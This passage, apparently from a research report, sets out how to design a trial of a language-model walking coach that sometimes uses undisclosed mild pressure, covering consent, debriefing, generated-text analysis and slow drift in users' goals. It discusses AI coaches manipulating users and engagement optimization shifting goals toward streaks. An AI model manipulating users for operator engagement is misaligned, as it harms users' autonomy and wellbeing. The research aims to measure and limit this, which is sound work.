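The operator's interest is whatever benefits the company that runs the coach, such as time in the app or a renewed subscription. A change in a user's goal from "have more energy" to "never break my streak" serves the company at least as well as it serves her. Raters who don't know which version of the coach she used should judge such changes.

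Engagement can rise without progress toward users' goals, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared three ways of teaching mindfulness to 45 people over 30 days: a website, a general chatbot and a chatbot built for the purpose. The purpose-built chatbot had the best weekly adherence and longer conversations than the general one, but the groups differed less clearly in how people said they felt. With so few people, the study could have missed a real benefit. Higher engagement without clearly better outcomes is therefore not proof that a chatbot helps people or that it manipulates them.

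Users can also prefer a method that makes them slightly worse at something. In the trial of the practice tool for therapists, students gave their highest ratings to an exercise that combined AI feedback with close reflection on single replies. But in their next session after that exercise, they asked strong questions, one of the four skills the researchers tracked, less often. The researchers suggest that students were trying out strategies the software didn't score. That is possible, but the decline only just reached statistical significance, so it may also be due to chance.

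Counting manipulative cues can't replace the disclosure contrast. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) analysed 1,035 conversations and found no correlation between the manipulative strategies that models detected and how far people's beliefs moved.

Withdrawal is the weakest part of the test for pressure, because every user received the same mixture of reminders, reasons and pressure. A fall in walking after week 8 can't be traced to any one of them. To learn whether pressure in particular leaves people dependent, a team would have to assign some users to a coach that never uses it.

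### When every message is different

With a fixed library of messages, researchers know exactly which message they tested. But if a language model writes the messages, the trial randomizes the instruction given to the model, and nobody chooses the wording in advance. The model might write "Four days in a row, don't stop now" for one user and "It'd be a shame to waste this week's effort" for another.

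The comparison between instructions is still valid. It measures the average effect of telling this model to apply mild pressure, through whatever texts it then tends to write, but doesn't show which feature of those texts mattered. Pressure messages may be shorter. If they average 25 fewer words than messages that give reasons, and every ten extra words reduce the step count by four, length alone would account for the 10-step advantage of undisclosed pressure in the example.

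Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that an instruction can change more than its designers intended. When the chatbot had body data and instructions to adapt to them, its replies contained questions less often (68% against 92%). It might therefore have been more persuasive because its style was more assertive, but the researchers couldn't tell.

Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, treat the generated text as a random treatment. Their method, called GAMBITTS, separates what the system chooses from what the user receives, using two models:

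Z ~ f₁(A, X) and E[Y | Z, X] = m₂(Z, X)

Here A is the instruction, X is the user's situation and Y is the outcome, such as steps walked. Z summarizes the text in a few numbers, which might measure its length, warmth and urgency. The first model predicts what kind of text an instruction will produce, and the second predicts how people respond to that kind of text. The algorithm chooses an instruction by Thompson sampling over both models, averaging over the texts each instruction might produce.

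This makes learning faster because evidence about one instruction also applies to others that produce similar texts. A team can also fit the first model before the trial by generating thousands of messages without sending any. In simulations, GAMBITTS outperformed standard bandits. Its weakness is that the summary, Z, can leave out what people respond to. If Z measures only length and warmth, for example, the method will miss any response to guilt.

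The walking trial assigns instructions at random, so the team would use the two models mainly for analysis. The models could help explain whether pressure works through urgency, guilt or brevity. But these explanations can mislead if the coach adapts its wording to the user. For example, if it writes sterner messages to people who missed yesterday's walk, sternness will look ineffective because those people were already walking less.

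Having five candidates for each prompt reduces this problem. The model writes all five for the same user at the same moment, and the app picks one at random with known probabilities. Over many prompts, researchers can compare outcomes when the app happened to pick a sterner candidate with outcomes when it picked a gentler one. The team has to store the unsent candidates too.

Even then, a sterner message may also be shorter or mention the streak more often. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text feature's effect can be badly biased when the feature varies along with the text's other content. It proposes generating texts that differ in a chosen feature, then removing the variation that other information explains. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024)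 uses a language model's internal representation of each text to make such estimates more accurate. Researchers usually can't access this representation in commercial models, but the method also works if they have an open model regenerate existing texts.

The team must also check that the model follows its instructions, because guilt in a "reasons" message will blur the contrast between message types. Automatic checks may not be good enough. When two DISARM researchers labelled tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11). Smith and colleagues instead had the chatbot specify a tactic before writing each reply, and used that plan as the label. The walking coach could do the same, and several people could read a sample of its texts to check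 that they match the plans.

### Memory and model updates

A coach with memory can carry one treatment into the next. For example, it may warn a user about her streak on Monday. On Tuesday, when the random draw calls for a plain reminder, it may write "You saved your streak yesterday, and your next walk is at 12:30," which repeats some of Monday's pressure.

The simplest remedy is to let the coach remember facts about the user, such as plans, injuries and working hours, but not the wording of its earlier prompts. Leaving out that wording may do little harm, since people in Song and colleagues' trial rated messages only slightly higher when the model could see what it had written over the last ten days. But if the finished product will have a full memory, a trial without one tests a different coach. The team could then randomly assign each person a coach with full or limited memory, though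 the sample size for that comparison would again be 200 users.

A company can update the model behind the coach halfway through a trial. Because the app randomizes messages every day, an update doesn't bias the comparison between pressure and reasons, but the result becomes an average over two versions of the coach. The team should use a model whose version it can fix, and record the version at every decision point in case it has to change. It should also let people join over several months. An update will then reach some users in their second week and others in their seventh, so researchers can separate its effect from the prompts losing their effect over time.

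Results from one model may also not apply to the next. Smith and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite over GPT-4o, which earlier work on hidden incentives had mainly used, partly because GPT-4o's unusual social style might have made their results less general. But in the e-book experiment, five models from different companies showed no significant differences in persuasiveness. That is mildly reassuring for a company switching between similar models, but people choose a book in minutes, so the finding may not hold over months of coaching. A company that changes its model should at least repeat the message checks and a shorter version of the trial.

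### Consent without full disclosure

Half the users can't give fully informed consent at the start, because the trial depends on their not knowing how the messages work. They can still agree to be left partly uninformed. Before anyone joins, the researchers should explain that the coach will try several methods of persuasion, that some messages may apply mild pressure, that they will withhold some details for 12 weeks, and that anyone can leave without losing payment.

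Such a warning makes the undisclosed group less naive, which probably shrinks the difference between the groups. A clear difference would therefore be more convincing, and a null result less convincing.

Earlier experiments withheld information for much less than twelve weeks. Wei and colleagues' ethics committee allowed them to hide the use of body data for two conversations of six to eight minutes about everyday opinions. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the same session that the charities, funds and supplements were invented, using a video, written information and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. An ethics board might reasonably refuse the longer period. If it does, the team could explain every technique to everyone on day 1 and randomize only whether the notes appear with each message. That version tests whether it helps to remind people of a technique when it is in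 use, which is a narrower question but still useful to designers.

### Exposing people to pressure

The average user would receive about 22 pressure messages in eight weeks. Each must be true, concern a goal the user set herself and pass a filter before the app sends it. The trial should ban messages that shame users, comment on their bodies or cite invented health risks. It should also exclude people with a history of eating disorders or an injury that makes walking unsafe. Users should be able to stop either the pressure messages or all prompts with one tap. Someone outside the team should watch for distress and have the power to end the trial.

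Many fitness apps already send streak warnings without measuring their effects on people, so a small, supervised trial could prevent more pressure than it causes. This argument justifies only mild pressure. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify inflicting real harm on participants, so their experiments used low-stakes choices. A trial limited to mild pressure can't show how people respond to a coach that shames them, so a company shouldn't use a reassuring result to defend harsher messages.

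Debriefing doesn't undo all of a trial's effects. In the DISARM experiment, participants trusted AI assistants in general less after the debriefing than before the study, whether or not they had seen warnings during the conversation. Some of that distrust may be healthy, but a trial could also lead someone to stop trusting a useful health app, and the consent form should mention that risk.

### Users who behave as they think they should

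People in trials often try to give researchers the results they seem to want. Users who see a note about pressure may guess that a good participant resists it. Measuring steps with a watch helps, because walking takes more effort than ticking a box, but someone can still skip a walk to show that they resisted the pressure.

The contrast between walking after reasons and walking after pressure removes the effect of any general wish to please, which would affect both alike, but not the effect of a wish to resist pressure in particular. The team can reduce this by describing the trial as a study of ways to encourage walking, which is true, and by using the same neutral tone in every note. Smith and colleagues asked people what they thought the chatbot's goal was before revealing it. The team could ask a similar question before the debriefing to find out how many users had guessed what the trial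 was about, then check whether the contrast is much smaller among those who hadn't. That check is only suggestive, because people who guess may differ in other ways.

Approval is more vulnerable to bias, because a user who has just heard a researcher explain a manipulative technique knows what answer sounds wise. The choice between money and more coaching matters for this reason, and a separate team with no stake in the coach should ask users again in month 6 whether they approve.

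### Values that change slowly

Randomizing single messages can't reveal a change that builds up over hundreds of them, because every user gets every kind of message. If the coach gradually teaches people to care more about streaks than about their health, they will still care about streaks when the app sends no message. Only comparing the two versions of the coach can detect this.

Users should therefore restate their goals in their own words in weeks 4, 8 and 12 and in month 6, without seeing their earlier answers. People's goals change for ordinary reasons, and the changes among users of the goal version show roughly how much. If 20% of the goal version's users drift towards caring about streaks, and 35% of the engagement version's users do, optimizing for engagement probably caused the extra 15 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, that difference would be only just detectable.

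Eight weeks may still be too short, though some changes show up sooner. In the study of relationship-seeking AI, people's sadness at ending conversations rose by about two percentage points a week in every condition, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But a change in what someone wants from exercise could take a year. A company is better placed than a university to look for such a slow change, because it can keep a few thousand randomly chosen users on the goal version while everyone else gets the standard product, and compare the two groups' goals every few months.
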